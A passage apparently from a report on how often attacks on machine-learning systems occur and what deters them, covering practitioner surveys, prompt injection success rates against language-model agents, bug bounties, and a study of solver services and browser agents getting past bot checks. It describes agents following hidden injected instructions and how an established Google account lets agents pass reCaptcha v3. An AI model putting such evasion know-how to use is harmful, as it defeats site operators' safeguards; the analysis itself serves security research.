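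The true number is probably higher, partly because some descriptions were too vague to classify. In addition, another respondent, when asked about a different kind of attack, mentioned users who tried out comments to learn what set off a spam filter and then shared their findings. This is a black-box attack carried out by hand, but the respondent had not listed it as a circumvention, perhaps because people who run spam filters see such behaviour as normal.

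Practitioners who thought evasion was irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders could not reach the necessary data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of claim in a larger survey, which asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and do. Only 4.1% gave outsiders enough access for a white-box attack, while 34.6% gave them enough for a black-box one. These figures measure access, so they don't show whether an attack would succeed.

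Most respondents either limited queries very strictly or did not limit them at all. About 37% allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% allowed an unlimited number. Only 5% set a limit between 100 and 1,000, although eight of the 11 black-box attacks in a research review needed that many queries. Those attacks also work on systems with higher limits, and altogether about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries. An attack that needed fewer than 100 could work against the systems of up to 44% of respondents. For many companies, then, an attack that saves a few hundred queries matters more than one that saves tens of thousands.

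The respondents to all three surveys were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, and could report only the attacks they noticed. The surveys date from 2020 to 2023. The 2023 survey excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it shows little about language-model services.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that a company should weigh the likelihood and frequency of attacks against the cost of a robust model. The surveys did not measure how common attacks are, but at companies whose staff recall hardly any, attacks are unlikely to make up anything near 7.1% of inputs, the share at which Goodfellow's hardened image classifier became worthwhile. A spam filter is different because much of its input comes from attackers.

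### Language-model services

There are also relatively few documented incidents involving deployed agents built on language models, although researchers have published extensively on attacks against such agents (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026).

The agents' defences do not explain the small number of incidents. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* compares the prompt injection success rates that developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell slightly over time, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. The developers chose which tests to run and report, so the true rates may be higher.

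Few cases have been published, which could mean that attackers have easier ways to make money and few attacks have taken place. It could also mean that victims don't notice when an assistant follows a hidden instruction, or that companies notice but keep the incidents to themselves. In any case, an agent that reads enough hostile text will probably follow some of it, so the harm depends on what the agent has permission to do. An assistant that can send e-mails, for example, is more dangerous than one that can only draft them.

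How companies invite reports affects how many they receive. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares AI vendors' bug bounty and disclosure policies with published research and incident reports. Vendors began to address AI weaknesses in these policies after researchers had started studying them and after the first incidents. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the policies, 70% of the mentions of AI date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the research papers. Before a policy covers a weakness, someone who finds it may not know whom to tell or whether the company will object.

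In Becker's terms, a bounty such as Anthropic's $15,000 also makes honest work more attractive. It might persuade someone who would otherwise sell a jailbreak to report it, but it is unlikely to affect someone who wants the forbidden answers.

### Why bans are hard to judge

An account ban shows that the company detected something, but not that the user gave up. For example, the Tumbler Ridge killer still carried out the attack after OpenAI banned their account.

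Deterrence is difficult to observe because it prevents attacks that would otherwise have happened. Suppose a service introduces identity checks and the number of harmful requests it detects falls from 1,000 a month to 400 (invented figures). Some attackers may have given up, but others may have moved to a competitor or learned to disguise their requests. The service's own records would look the same in each case. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have the service introduce the checks at different times for randomly chosen groups of new users, use planted requests to test whether its detection rate had changed, and look for a rise in attacks on other services.

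Comparing companies with and without defences could wrongly suggest that defences increase attacks. In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that organisations took more protective measures if they had already experienced a circumvention or expected an attack. Well-protected companies may therefore report more attacks than others because attacks led them to add defences. Counts of bans are also hard to interpret, since they rise both when more people attack and when monitoring improves.

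### Bot checks and the price of looking human

Websites have long tried to make automated abuse expensive, and their experience is a useful comparison because attackers can pay published prices to get past bot checks. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) built seven web forms protected by different versions of four widely used checks. They then tried to get through with seven commercial solver services and eight browser agents, which are language models that operate a web browser.

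A solver service uses software, human workers or both to pass the checks that websites use to confirm a visitor is human. The attacker's program sends the service a page's address, and the service returns a token that the website accepts as proof of a human visitor. Prices range from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand checks. The services passed puzzle-based checks every time, so at $2 per thousand, such a check adds a fifth of a cent to the attacker's cost per attempt.

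The solver services did much worse against reCaptcha v3, Google's invisible check, passing it only 23% of the time on average. It gives each visit a score from 0 to 1 and by default accepts visits that score at least 0.5. If a service charged $2 per thousand attempts, including failures, a thousand successes would cost about $8.70. Ousat and colleagues found at least one of the four systems on 35,786 popular sites, and reCaptcha v3 accounted for 67% of them.

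Browser agents could get past reCaptcha v3 without solving anything. Its score depended strongly on whether the visitor had an established Google account and used an ordinary copy of Chrome with data saved from earlier sessions. When the researchers supplied both, agents that had failed before got through without retraining. The same account worked with different agents and on different forms, and the check then added no measurable cost per attempt. For Cloudflare's Turnstile check, how the agent controlled the browser mattered more.

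An attacker who buys an established account pays once instead of for each attempt. If the account costs $50 (an invented price) and lasts for 100,000 attempts, it adds $0.50 per thousand attempts, less than most solver services charge. If Google stopped trusting the account after 1,000 attempts, it would add $50 per thousand. The number of uses therefore matters as much as the price of the account, as it did when several Google accounts shared one SIM card.

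Ousat and colleagues used their own test sites, but they also cite evidence from real attacks. In one analysis of 22 groups that try stolen passwords on many websites, 65% of the attacks combined solver services with home internet connections that hide the traffic's origin, although 85% of the organisations attacked had some form of bot detection. A separate estimate puts the market for solver services at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year.

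The checks did not deter these attackers, who paid the extra cost, but others may have given up and would not appear in such figures. Even if the checks do not stop an attacker, they can reduce the number of attempts the attacker can afford. Raising the cost further is difficult, because websites adopted invisible checks largely to avoid puzzles that drive customers away. Any stricter test of a visitor's browser or account must still let through ordinary people with new computers, new accounts or no Google account.
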